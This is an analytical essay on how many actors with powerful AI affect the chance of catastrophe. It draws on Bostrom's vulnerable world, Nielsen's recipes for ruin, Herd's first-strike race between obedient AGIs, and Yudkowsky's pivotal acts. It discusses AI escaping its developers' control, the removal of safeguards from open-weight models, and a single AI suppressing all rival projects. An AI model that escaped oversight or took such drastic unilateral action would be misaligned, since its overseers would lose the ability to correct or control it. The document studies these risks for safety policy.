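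The economist Scott Barrett gives a global example of each in Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods*. Limiting climate change depends on the total of all countries' emissions. Deflecting an asteroid would take a single best effort, which one country would have good reason to pay for alone. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, because the disease could have spread again from any country that failed to contain it. Somalia, the last country to contain it, had a government that could help at the time, but it collapsed in 1991. Barrett doubts that the world could eradicate smallpox today.

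Finding a cheap and reliable alignment method is a best-shot problem if everyone can use the method and wants to, because one team's success is then enough. Getting every actor to refrain from a dangerous use is a weakest-link problem, because one actor's failure is enough to cause harm. Adding actors therefore makes the first problem easier and the second harder. If fifty research teams each have an independent 5 per cent chance of finding the method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92 per cent. If fifty developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is also 92 per cent.

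Hirshleifer's results offer some hope here. People undersupply a public good less under the weakest-link rule than under the standard one, because nobody can leave the work to others when everyone's contribution is essential. They undersupply it more under the best-shot rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this pattern in experiments, where people tried to free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

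This hope weakens when actors differ. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the same three rules to computer systems whose reliability depends on many people's efforts. Under the weakest-link rule, the person with the least to gain relative to the burden of effort determines the system's reliability. If everyone is identical, adding people makes no difference. If the burden varies between people, each new person might be the least willing so far, so the system gets less reliable as it grows.

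The incentives are also worse for AI than they were for smallpox. A country that neglected vaccination gained little, and according to Barrett each country wanted to do its part as long as all the others did theirs. A developer who ignores a limit on AI may gain a valuable product and bear only a small share of the risk. In the worked example, that developer has a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster in any given year, so it could easily conclude the rule was unnecessary. These incentives are closer to those of climate change, where each country gains by letting others act, although with AI a single failure can undo everyone's work. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* covers agreements about what states ought not to do in a separate chapter from weakest links.

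### Mistakes by well-meaning actors

Unbound actors can be dangerous without being malicious or selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Each member can take a certain action alone, and does so if they estimate that its value is positive. If the action is harmful, a larger group is more likely to include someone who overestimates its value enough to take it.

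Their formula has the same form as the one for survival. Let p now be the chance that one member mistakes the harmful action for a good one. The chance that at least one of N members does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N

In one of their examples, the true value is −1 and the members' errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A single member has a 16 per cent chance of making the mistake. The chance that at least one member makes it is about 50 per cent in a group of four and 97 per cent in a group of twenty. The risk rises even though nobody is biased or unusually careless, because the most optimistic member decides what happens and that member's estimate tends to be further off in a larger group.

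Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so, but the country had almost no wild rabbits at the time. Austin reportedly expected a few rabbits to do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. A developer who thinks a powerful model is safe to publish could make the same mistake, and publication would be just as hard to undo.

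The curse can also work in reverse, when any member can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues mention treaties that take effect only after every signatory ratifies them. A rule meant to keep one optimist from acting alone can therefore let a single pessimist block the whole group.

Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which each member should be more reluctant to act alone when others could act too. They calculate thresholds for a case where the action is as likely to be good as bad. Someone deciding alone should go ahead on any positive estimate of the action's value. With two people, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, above 1. The calculation assumes that everyone follows the rule. A catastrophic action is again a weakest-link problem, because one person who has never heard of the principle can do what all the others have decided against.

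*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support so much caution, and quotes a passage in which Bostrom and colleagues concede this. This is a fair objection to conformity as a general rule, since people who ignored the consensus have often done a lot of good. It has less force against the argument about AI, which concerns an action that could lead to a catastrophe nobody can stop. The benefits of many good decisions can make up for a harm like the rabbits, but not for a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers.

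### How much depends on the assumptions

The 8 per cent figure, for fifty unbound actors over 50 years, depends on simple assumptions about who the actors are and how they fail. More realistic assumptions can make the figure much higher or lower.

The risks from different actors may not be independent. Developers use similar methods and often the same published models, so their systems may all be safe or all be dangerous. Suppose there is an even chance that the technology is harmless and an even chance that p is 0.2 per cent for everyone. The average p is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of survival with fifty unbound actors rises from 8 to 50 per cent. With five, it rises only from 78 to 80 per cent. Improving compliance from 99 to 99.9 per cent therefore helps less than in the original example, because in half of the cases there was no danger to prevent.

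Actors may also stop complying together, for example if a political crisis ends the agreement. Suppose 99.9 per cent comply, but each year there is a 1 per cent chance that the whole regime collapses and leaves all 5,000 actors unbound. Catastrophe would almost certainly follow within a year of a collapse. The chance of surviving 50 years therefore falls from 78 to about 47 per cent.

The example also gives every unbound actor the same p, but a cautious university and a doomsday cult would pose very different risks. Suppose that one of the fifty has a 4.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and the other 49 have a 0.01 per cent chance each. The chance of survival is still 8 per cent, but stopping that one actor raises it to 78 per cent. Regulators who could identify the most dangerous actors would not need near-universal compliance.

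However, the risk also depends on who refuses to comply. Those actors are probably more dangerous than average, since any reckless ones among the 5,000 are the most likely to ignore the rule. If each unbound actor has a p of 1 per cent, ten times the original figure, even 99.9 per cent compliance gives only an 8 per cent chance of survival, and 99 per cent compliance gives practically none.

Most actors may never want the capability. If only 1 per cent of the 5,000 would ever use it, just fifty would be unrestrained without a rule. If 90 per cent of those fifty obeyed a rule, five would remain, which again gives 78 per cent. Such a rule would be easy to misjudge, because counting the other 4,950 as compliant would put compliance at 99 per cent before the rule had restrained anybody.

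How reassuring this is depends on the danger. N may be small for deliberate attacks, because very few people want to start a pandemic. But many people want an AI that can do profitable work, and if such a system might escape its maker's control, any of them could accidentally cause a catastrophe.

The last assumption is that p stays the same while technology advances. Whether an attack succeeds may depend on how far the attacker's abilities exceed the defender's, and defenders improve too. Varian's paper includes a model in which only the difference between the attacker's effort and the defender's matters. If defence takes little effort relative to what the defender stands to lose, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter attacks. If attacking brings a better return on effort than defending, the defender has to make the greatest possible effort and still faces attacks.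 The model is a better fit for a criminal who weighs effort against gain than for an AI system that has escaped from a careless developer.

Suppose better defences halve every actor's p every ten years while the number of unbound actors stays at fifty. The chance of surviving 50 years without a catastrophe rises from 8 to about 50 per cent. The chance of never having one is only slightly lower, at about 49 per cent, because most of the danger comes early. But if the number of unbound actors doubles every ten years, the two trends cancel out, so the hazard rate stays at about 5 per cent a year and the chance of surviving 50 years stays at 8 per cent.

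## Why solving alignment once might not be enough

Suppose a research team publishes a reliable alignment method. Developers could then avoid the accident that many researchers fear most, an AI that pursues goals nobody gave it. The accident could still happen if some developers ignored the method or users later undid its effects. The method would also not stop people who want their AI to cause harm.

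### Three gaps between a method and its universal use

First, a developer in a hurry may skip a safety method if it costs money, delays a product or makes a model less useful. Even a free improvement can spread unevenly. A company that runs a closed model can update it for every customer at once, but a fix for an open-weight model helps only if developers who build on the model choose to install it, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). A method discovered in 2028 would not by itself change copies of a model published in 2027.

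People can also remove safeguards. This is much easier with open-weight models than with closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and models that resist such tampering are still a research goal in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Many users have neither the skill nor any reason to try, so the concern is the few who are determined to do it.

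The last gap is that an AI that reliably does what its user wants will also do what a malicious user wants, as with Carlsmith's doomsday cult. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), the alignment researcher Seth Herd distinguishes intent alignment, which makes an AI follow the orders of whoever is in charge of it, from value alignment, which gives the AI good values of its own, so that it would refuse to help the cult. Herd expects the first AGIs to follow orders, because that is probably easier to achieve and because people who run AI projects like power. Value alignment would close this gap only where the safeguards stay in place, since, as one reader of Herd's essay points out, people can easily turn an open model with good values into one that simply obeys.

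Making the alignment method cheaper would help more developers adopt it, but it would not make them comply with a requirement to use it. Keeping a model's weights private makes its safeguards harder to remove, but this protects the world only while every developer with a comparable model does the same.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), treats the spread of dangerous abilities as a problem for technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

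The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. If technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation first leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

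1. States cannot monitor and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to do things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital national security interests are at stake.
3. Many actors have the usual wide range of human motives. Most care a good deal about their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

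Bostrom's main example is an imagined history with "easy nukes", in which a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass are enough to make an atomic bomb. Real atomic bombs need fissile material, which is hard to make. In the imagined history, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and someone else would soon have had the same idea. Governments could have closed physics departments or confiscated glass, but some people would have built bombs anyway. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million (8,000 people in a world of 8 billion) would want to destroy a city and could not be deterred.

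How easy a technology has to be to use before it threatens civilisation depends on how much damage each use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead release a disease that killed billions, Bostrom expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

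A vulnerability can close again if protective technology becomes affordable or people lose the ability to make the weapon. Otherwise, the world stays vulnerable permanently and must keep up whatever protects it. Bostrom does not claim that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom considers four remedies, beginning with restrictions on technology. Stopping all invention is unrealistic, and Bostrom would count permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. Avoiding especially dangerous research and developing protective technologies before the threats they protect against can still make sense. This gives us more time, but it doesn't solve the problem if destruction remains easier than protection once both technologies are mature.

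A different remedy is to change what people want, so that fewer would choose to cause mass destruction. Bostrom calls the people who would do so the "apocalyptic residual", and estimates that halving their number would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent. The reduction is small because nobody knows whether it would take one attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number required is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over five orders of magnitude. Halving the number of attackers helps only if there were enough before and too few afterwards. For that to happen, the number required must lie within one particular factor of two, which has a probability of log₁₀(2)/5, or about 6 per cent.

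This leaves much stronger policing and much stronger global governance. States would need to be able to stop anyone who began to prepare an act of mass destruction. Global governance would have to prevent states from using such technology themselves and make sure every state policed its own people, since a single state that refused could shelter an attacker. Bostrom argues that the two together would protect against most vulnerabilities. The policing might have to be ready in advance, because there could be only hours or days of warning.

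### Where AI fits and where it does not

AI resembles easy nukes when it supplies expertise that an attacker lacks. According to the online essay *AI and Cheap Weapons*, this matters most for weapons that are hard to build mainly because of the knowledge required, such as biological ones.

Loss of control is a worse fit because it can happen to a developer who means no harm, so it doesn't require an apocalyptic residual. Bostrom allows for such dangers. Responsible people might go ahead with a new technology after ordinary scrutiny and turn out to be wrong. Competition might also push them into risks they would rather avoid. In a race to build superintelligence, for example, the leader might have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

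If such an AI became cheap, finding and stopping a few fanatics would not be enough. Bostrom also notes that caution by the first actor helps little if "an onrush of incautious actors" follows, unless something else has made the world safe in the meantime. A leading laboratory's success in aligning its own systems would help little for the same reason.

AI also differs from glass and batteries in that it can help the police. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software checks the recordings as they arrive and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. Bostrom calculates that if this cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of its GDP. Cheaper AI would therefore make enforcement cheaper as well as spreading the danger. Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could also help a despot stay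 in power.

### Nielsen's recipes for ruin

In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that people who worry about AI focus too much on machines that escape control. He expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to speed up science greatly, and thinks that any deep understanding of nature can serve good and bad ends. Quantum mechanics, for instance, led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. A superintelligence might discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology able to kill most or all of humanity. AI could find such a recipe much sooner than people would, and reduce the skill and money needed to carry it out.

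An aligned AI would refuse to help with this. Nielsen doubts that such refusals would protect the world for long, because other people would build systems that do help. Armed forces and many open-source developers are unlikely to accept an AI that withholds dangerous truths. Nielsen adds that an unrestricted AI is easier to build than an aligned one, because understanding the world is a clear goal that researchers can test against reality, whereas people disagree about what an AI should refuse to reveal and keep changing their minds.

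For Nielsen, the basic danger is the destructive power that AI makes available, whether people or machines use it. A rogue superintelligence is only one example. Learning how to keep machines obedient would remove only part of the danger, because people could still use that power destructively even if machines never rebelled.

Nielsen's hypothesis is narrower than Bostrom's, because a recipe for ruin has to be cheap, while Bostrom's black ball could be a technology that only a few states can afford. Nielsen admits that the first superintelligence will probably cost too much to be a recipe for ruin. He expects cheaper versions to follow, which is the first step of the argument from falling costs.

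Nielsen also claims that alignment work can increase the danger. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. AI safety researchers developed it, and it made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the fastest-adopted consumer products in history. That success helped start a race to build superintelligence. Nielsen calls such work "market-supplied safety", because companies have commercial reasons to pay for it. He would rather people worked on governance and on defences outside the AI companies.

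The claim that alignment leaves the danger in place is stronger than the claim that alignment work speeds it up. The first follows if recipes for ruin exist and enough people can get an AI that will help them find and use one. The second depends on what would have happened without RLHF, which nobody can observe. Companies that wanted a polite chatbot would have had good reason to look for another method. Nielsen calls the issue "genuinely very complicated" and thinks alignment work may have made it less likely that a single superintelligence ends up controlling the world.

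Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's, raises an objection based on that possibility. He argues that if one superintelligence is going to take control of the world, for good or ill, then the priority is to align it. Nielsen replies that alignment would still be only a means to safety, and one that companies will fund anyway. But Nielsen's conclusion depends on many actors continuing to build powerful AI. If a single aligned system prevented anyone from building a rival, solving alignment once could be enough.

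In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity's survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, though maintaining the threat took a sizeable share of the world's resources. Nielsen thinks that by 2026 bioengineering had plausibly made world-changing destruction possible for smaller actors at much lower cost. How vulnerable the world is depends on its institutions as well as its technology.

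The essay also compares aligning an AI to making matches safe. People prevent fires with fire-resistant materials, building codes and alarms, not by designing matches that won't burn houses down. An estimate that Nielsen cites puts the total cost of fire in the United States at about 1.9 per cent of GDP, with $273 billion spent on protection in 2014 and $55 billion in losses. Nielsen calls the equivalent work for AI "external alignment", and thinks that a civilisation has to solve the alignment problem "over and over again" as new threats appear. Even if superintelligent machines replaced humanity, they would have to worry about their own successors.

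Towns must always maintain fire safety, but they can tolerate some failures, as they can with laws against burglary. Most fires destroy only a building or two, so a town can improve its rules after each disaster. A recipe for ruin might leave no chance to improve the rules after the first failure.

### Herd's race between obedient AIs

Herd also assumes that researchers solve alignment, but the danger he describes comes from conflict between the people who control AGIs. It needs no undiscovered technology as cheap as a recipe for ruin. His argument has four steps:

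1. The first AGIs follow the orders of the people in charge of them.
2. Those people hold back from a pivotal act, meaning a decisive good action that stops others from building AI that destroys the world, because it would be risky or bloody.
3. AGIs therefore spread to more and more people, and soon become able to improve themselves.
4. Whoever attacks first probably wins, because an AGI can hide while it rapidly increases its intelligence and its power to attack.

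Herd compares the result to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others even though all would do better by cooperating. This game is played only once, so nobody can build trust or punish a betrayal later, and the number of players keeps rising. The world has so far survived a similar standoff over nuclear weapons, but that one involves only nine countries. Herd adds that an AGI might let its owner win without being destroyed in return.

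As more players acquire AGI, even those who prefer peace may have reason to attack first. Suppose, for illustration, that a player values lasting peace at 1, defeat at 0 and an attempt to strike first at 0.5, because it would be bloody and might fail. If each of the other N − 1 players has an independent 2 per cent chance of striking first, waiting is worth 0.98^(N−1), the chance that none of them does. That is 0.85 with nine players but just below 0.5 with 36, so attacking is then better than waiting. If the players expected one another to reason this way, they would fear an attack more, and attacking would become the better choice with fewer players.

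One reader replied that the second and fourth steps conflict. If the first attack wins, the winner can stop everyone else from building a rival AI, so a well-meaning group could use the same abilities for a pivotal act. If a pivotal act is too hard, a malicious attacker can't stop new rivals from appearing either.

Herd agrees that the abilities are the same, but answers that a feasible act can still involve bloodshed. Decent people may delay for that reason, so the most ruthless actor may strike first and control the future. After the discussion, Herd revised part of his argument. He now thinks the first groups with AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spreads, even if it is risky. He hopes they will instead declare a worldwide moratorium, use their AGIs to enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits widely.

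The reply refutes the claim that nobody could end the race early, but the worry about who would end it remains. It also means Herd's scenario does not lead to a permanent need for universal restraint. If a first strike can win, the period of competition among many AGIs lasts only until somebody launches one. Everyone's restraint would matter until then, and afterwards the future would depend on the winner.

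Other readers doubted that attackers have such an advantage. One argued that defenders would also have AGIs, and far more resources, so rapid growth would help both sides. Herd answers that a ruthless actor would be the first to put everything into growth, and that releasing destructive energy is easier than withstanding it, but he admits that the real balance is unknown. Another reader pointed out that every player would have superhuman advice, so their AIs would presumably tell them if an attack was likely to end in disaster and cooperation offered most players something better. Herd hopes so, but is not sure that such a cooperative arrangement exists. He thinks a handful of governments with superintelligences could coexist for a time, but not indefinitely unless they find new ways to cooperate.

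### Reasons to doubt the conclusion

Nielsen acknowledges that nobody has yet found a recipe for ruin. The economist Robin Hanson goes further in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, saying he has yet to see any data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. He also warns that extreme and very unlikely cases are a poor basis for policy. The cyber tests described earlier come closer to the data Hanson asks for, since they show a harmful skill reaching the public within months, but they measure what models can do in tests rather than the damage people can do in the world.

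The lack of a known recipe is weak evidence that none exists. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains. Its inhabitants would hardly ever see a fire, so the idea of a planet-wide fire would seem absurd to them. Once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could start one. Nielsen also mentions Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry but insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off.

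These examples show only that a recipe could exist. The rival view, which Nielsen calls the "Friendly World Hypothesis", is that even under the semi-anarchic default condition, it is extremely unlikely that any technology will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable. He describes a range of positions between the two views and reports no decisive evidence for either.

Institutions have also adapted to many new dangers, which Nielsen considers the best sceptical reply to his own argument. Governments responded to ozone damage with the Montreal Protocol and to the spread of nuclear weapons with the non-proliferation treaty. People in 5000 BCE might have expected a thousandfold increase in each person's destructive power to end only in ruin, but their descendants developed the rule of law and better government. Smaller AI disasters could prompt similar changes before a large one happens.

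Nielsen worries that AI may produce new threats faster than institutions can respond. Bostrom adds that states may not act even on a danger everyone recognises. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Past successes are good evidence about dangers that begin small and leave time to learn, but much weaker evidence about a technology whose first serious failure could leave no chance to recover.

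Alignment might also become so cheap and useful that most actors adopt it without being forced. Developers have a selfish reason to want alignment, because an AI that ignores its owner is of little use. In 2016 Microsoft was publicly embarrassed when its chatbot Tay learned to repeat racist abuse, and Nielsen thinks this encouraged OpenAI and Anthropic to develop better safety techniques. He considers Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, a partial exception because it uses similar techniques with different limits. Commercial pressure can work very well, as in air travel, where deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fiftyfold in fifty years.

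Nielsen argues that markets supply safety when customers quickly notice its absence, but do worse when the harm comes late or falls on other people. A model that behaved well for years before it failed would give buyers little reason to pay for more safety. If a model helped its owner attack someone else, the owner might not want to fix anything. Markets are therefore more likely to close the adoption gap than the obedience gap.

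How much this would help depends on where the danger comes from. In the earlier example, the world had an 8 per cent chance of surviving 50 years with fifty unbound actors. Suppose accidents make up nine tenths of this risk, and everyone voluntarily adopts a method that prevents them all. The chance of survival rises to 78 per cent, but drops back to 8 per cent if falling costs later multiply the number of actors by ten. If accidents make up only a tenth of the risk, the same method raises the chance of survival from 8 to just 11 per cent.

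## The pivotal act as a way to avoid permanent compliance

The idea of a pivotal act comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in 2022 that humanity needs one to survive. If an actor with a safe and very powerful AI stopped everyone else from building a dangerous one, the world would no longer depend on others choosing not to build it.

### Yudkowsky's case against relying on restraint

Yudkowsky makes this argument in points 4 to 7 of his list of reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone. The argument relies on an earlier point, that people must align the first dangerously capable AI on the first try, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody alive to try again.

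In point 4, Yudkowsky argues that the world cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He wrote that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so too. Weaker and weaker actors will follow, each with a smaller share of the world's computing power. If all the powerful actors hold back together, that "just delays this time limit". Removing the limit would require both hardware and software progress to stop completely everywhere.

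Point 5 is that building only weak, harmless AI doesn't help either. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one does not prevent a careless rival from destroying the world six months later. The same is true of an AI too weak to do harm if it is also too weak to stop the rival.

The conclusion in point 6 is that while only one or a few actors have AGI, they must use it for a task large enough to prevent anyone else from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. No small task would be enough, according to point 7, because preventing every other AGI project takes a lot of power. If a harmless AI could do it, people could probably do it now without AI.

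Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". He says he does not advocate this and uses it only as a mild overestimate of how powerful the AI would have to be. Tiny machines would have to hunt down chips all over the world, in conditions so complicated that aligning the AI in charge would be needlessly hard. He has an easier act in mind but doesn't name it, because every act he knows of is too extreme for mainstream politics. With the GPU example, he can truthfully tell anyone who is outraged that he has no plan to do it. He also uses the example to test alignment proposals, by asking whether the method could align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world.

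He had made much the same case a year earlier. In a published conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021), he said that even in the best case there would be a period of three months to two years in which very few actors had AGI. In 2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by roughly two to seven months on the measures described earlier. If AGI spread as quickly, the period would be near the short end of Yudkowsky's range.

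Ngo suggested a gentler pivotal act, using AI to make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous than having an AI design tiny machines, because the AI would need to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. Ngo said this was a crux for him. Point 7 depends on the assumption that anything people cannot do today requires an AI powerful enough to be dangerous. If a wide range of AIs can help a great deal but cannot take over, one drastic act is much less necessary.

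### What makes an act pivotal

Yudkowsky's definition appeared in 2015 on Arbital, a website that explained technical ideas. Arbital defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The term originally covered disasters as well, but by late 2021 researchers used it only for good events that settle the outcome or make a good one far more likely. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (Raemon, 2022) reports that few people discussed the term before 2020, and that it spread after the release of the 2021 conversations.

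Arbital calls "pivotal act" a "guarded" term and asks readers not to stretch it, because people whose work matters less than they hoped may be tempted to argue that it is still relevant in some roundabout way. For example, an AI that only proved theorems would advance mathematics, which helps alignment research, but it would not qualify because the world would still be in danger. An AI that copied fifty researchers into computers and ran them at 10,000 times normal speed would qualify, because each of them would have more than 800 years to work on alignment for every month that rival projects had.

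Arbital also compares the future to a deck of cards in which red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are bad ones. Dealing continues until an ace comes up. Raising the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal, but dealing 1 per cent more slowly would not.

Raemon complains that people often call something a pivotal act when it would only delay AGI by a few years or decades. One reader replied that a delay can count if there is a plan for using it. For example, a six-year delay is enough if another project would make the world safe within six years. Without such a plan, the act has to hold AGI back for as long as it takes to find one. A true pivotal act is a one-time correction by definition, but it is hard to know in advance whether a particular act would be one.

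The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, built its strategy around this idea. MIRI (2017) worked backwards from a good long-term future. To choose such a future wisely, humanity would need a stable period without urgent threats, which would require "a preceding end to the acute risk period". The acute risk period is the time when some actor could suddenly cause a global catastrophe with new technology. MIRI expected that ending it would take a technology that people could develop soon enough only with the help of AGI.

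The AGI would have only the abilities it needed for that job, since MIRI expected each additional ability to make alignment harder. Its builders would need good security, a commitment to the common good, a detailed understanding of how their system worked, and a big enough lead over rivals to spend a long time on safety. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all its conditions.

### One success in place of everyone's restraint

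Getting every actor to hold back is a weakest-link problem. A pivotal act would replace it with a best-shot problem, in which one group's success is enough. The number of reckless actors would no longer matter, because none of them could build the dangerous system.

The attempt could itself go wrong. Suppose it has a chance a of making the world safe for good and a chance b of causing a catastrophe, and otherwise fails harmlessly. Let S be the world's chance of survival if nobody makes the attempt. The attempt improves the world's chances if

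a + (1 − a − b)S > S, or equivalently a/(a + b) > S

In the earlier example with fifty unbound actors, S was about 8 per cent over 50 years, so the attempt would be worth making even if it were eleven times as likely to destroy the world as to save it. With only five unbound actors, S was 78 per cent, so the attempt would be worth making only if success were at least about three and a half times as likely as catastrophe.

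The case for a pivotal act therefore depends heavily on how bad the alternatives are. Yudkowsky thinks they are almost hopeless. He wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI that completed a pivotal task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. Someone who puts S at 78 per cent should find that appalling, even if they otherwise agree with him.

The formula also assumes that whoever makes the attempt knows a and b. In practice, several groups might be able to act, each with its own estimate, and the most optimistic group would go first. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, with an attempt to save the world as the mistaken action.

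### When defence would come too late

A pre-emptive act is necessary only if waiting for an attack and then resisting it would fail. Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, argues that this depends on what kind of technology would decide a conflict between powerful AI systems. He concludes that a pre-emptive act is needed if that technology favours either attackers over defenders or the more intelligent side over the better equipped one, and if someone can also develop and use it cheaply or quietly.

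To explain the advantage of intelligence, Tyre imagines two AIs that each command a fleet of drones, one AI 50% more intelligent than the other, and asks how many extra drones the less intelligent one would need to make up the difference. If a few are enough, people could hold off a more intelligent AI, because they start with far more resources. If even a huge fleet would lose, people have to prevent the more intelligent AI from existing.

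Nuclear weapons strongly favour the attacker, but they are so hard to make that other countries have been able to limit their spread. Governments have some chance of enforcing a ban on a weapon that is expensive and easy to notice, but Tyre sees pre-emption as the only remedy for a cheap one.

Tyre thinks the conditions probably hold, because an attacker can choose any method, so a defender has to be ready for all of them. If twenty possible technologies each had an independent 10 per cent chance of meeting the conditions, the chance that at least one did would be 88 per cent. New inventions would also keep adding to the number of possible technologies. Even if defenders had the advantage when the first powerful AIs arrived, he expects that it might last only months.

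A reader objected that this argument would also imply false conclusions about ordinary wars, since Russia could choose among many ways of attacking Ukraine and still did not crush it. Tyre replies that conquerors usually want to keep what they attack, whereas an AI might want to eliminate a future competitor. He adds that people remember few wars in which one side had an overwhelming advantage because those wars end so quickly. He is unsure how far this answers the objection. An attacker also has to win the whole conflict. In the First World War, German submarines did enormous damage to Allied shipping in the Atlantic, but winning there would not have guaranteed winning the war.

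If Tyre's conditions fail, many fairly well aligned AIs might together defeat even the most powerful one, provided it is not too far ahead of them and they don't conspire with it. His conditions don't specify who should act. He says the act could come from one group, a state or a coalition of states, and the choice among these matters a great deal to critics of pivotal acts.

### Whether the act would really be one-time

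A pivotal act has to reach every rival. One engineer who doubted the idea pointed to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Its creators knew exactly what equipment they were attacking and probably had the resources of two states, but they destroyed perhaps only 10 per cent of the centrifuges. To stop all AI projects, an attacker would have to break into many different systems at once, including some with no connection to the internet. An attack that stopped 99 per cent of 5,000 projects would leave fifty running, so the weakest-link problem would remain.

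The engineer also doubted that a superintelligence could avoid this by inventing new machines. Somebody would have to build and test them, and when he wrote in 2022, ordinary electronic parts took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive and some took over a year. Rivals or governments would probably notice a factory making them. This is a good objection to a plan that has to work in secret within a few months. It is weaker if the AI can manufacture things quickly with existing equipment, and robotics may have made that easier by the time anyone has such an AI.

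Suppression also has to be maintained. Destroying every GPU would leave people who know how to make more, and better algorithms would let them get by with fewer. Yudkowsky's point 4 implies that this would only delay progress unless something kept preventing it. Another defender of pivotal acts prefers a milder version, in which thousands of fast-running copies of the best human thinkers watch the world's AGI projects and step in before any of them becomes dangerous. They would have to keep watching for as long as anyone could start a new project.

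Even so, the act would greatly reduce the number of actors whose good behaviour the world relies on. Suppose a single guardian system prevents all dangerous projects, and each year it has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in a way that leads to catastrophe. The world would have a 95 per cent chance of surviving 50 years, compared with 78 per cent if five unrestrained actors each posed the same yearly risk. Even with the guardian, however, the chance of surviving a thousand years would be only 37 per cent, so somebody would still have to use the extra time to find a permanent solution.

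That may be harder than it sounds, even without outside threats. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* (Cederborg, 2024) describes a group whose members have enhanced their own intelligence. A limited AI has uploaded them into a computer, where they can work for as long as they like. The AI keeps them calm and sane and removes all danger from competitors. A majority can launch a "sovereign" AI that will shape the future, and can also take away a member's vote.

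The group has enhanced itself in stages, trying each new method on only a quarter of its members in case of side effects. The most recently enhanced members realise that the latest method has changed their values. The rest of the group may take away their votes if it finds out, so these members have a reason to press for a launch before anyone notices. They are also the cleverest people in the group, and probably the most persuasive. The group could therefore launch an AI whose goals nobody has examined properly, even though the group has unlimited time to examine them.

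Cederborg worries that a proposed goal can look good for years and still be terrible. One well-known proposal would have an AI work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better, then settle their disagreements through a kind of parliament. The proposal turned out to give extra influence to anyone who valued hurting others for its own sake. Someone could know how to make an AI pursue a goal exactly and still be bad at noticing such flaws.

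Ordinary politics could also create time pressure, even without enhanced humans. Suppose launching the sovereign AI requires a two-thirds majority in a referendum, and one design has 70 per cent support but loses a percentage point every year. Its supporters have a little over three years before they lose their two-thirds majority, so they may prefer a risky launch now to none at all.

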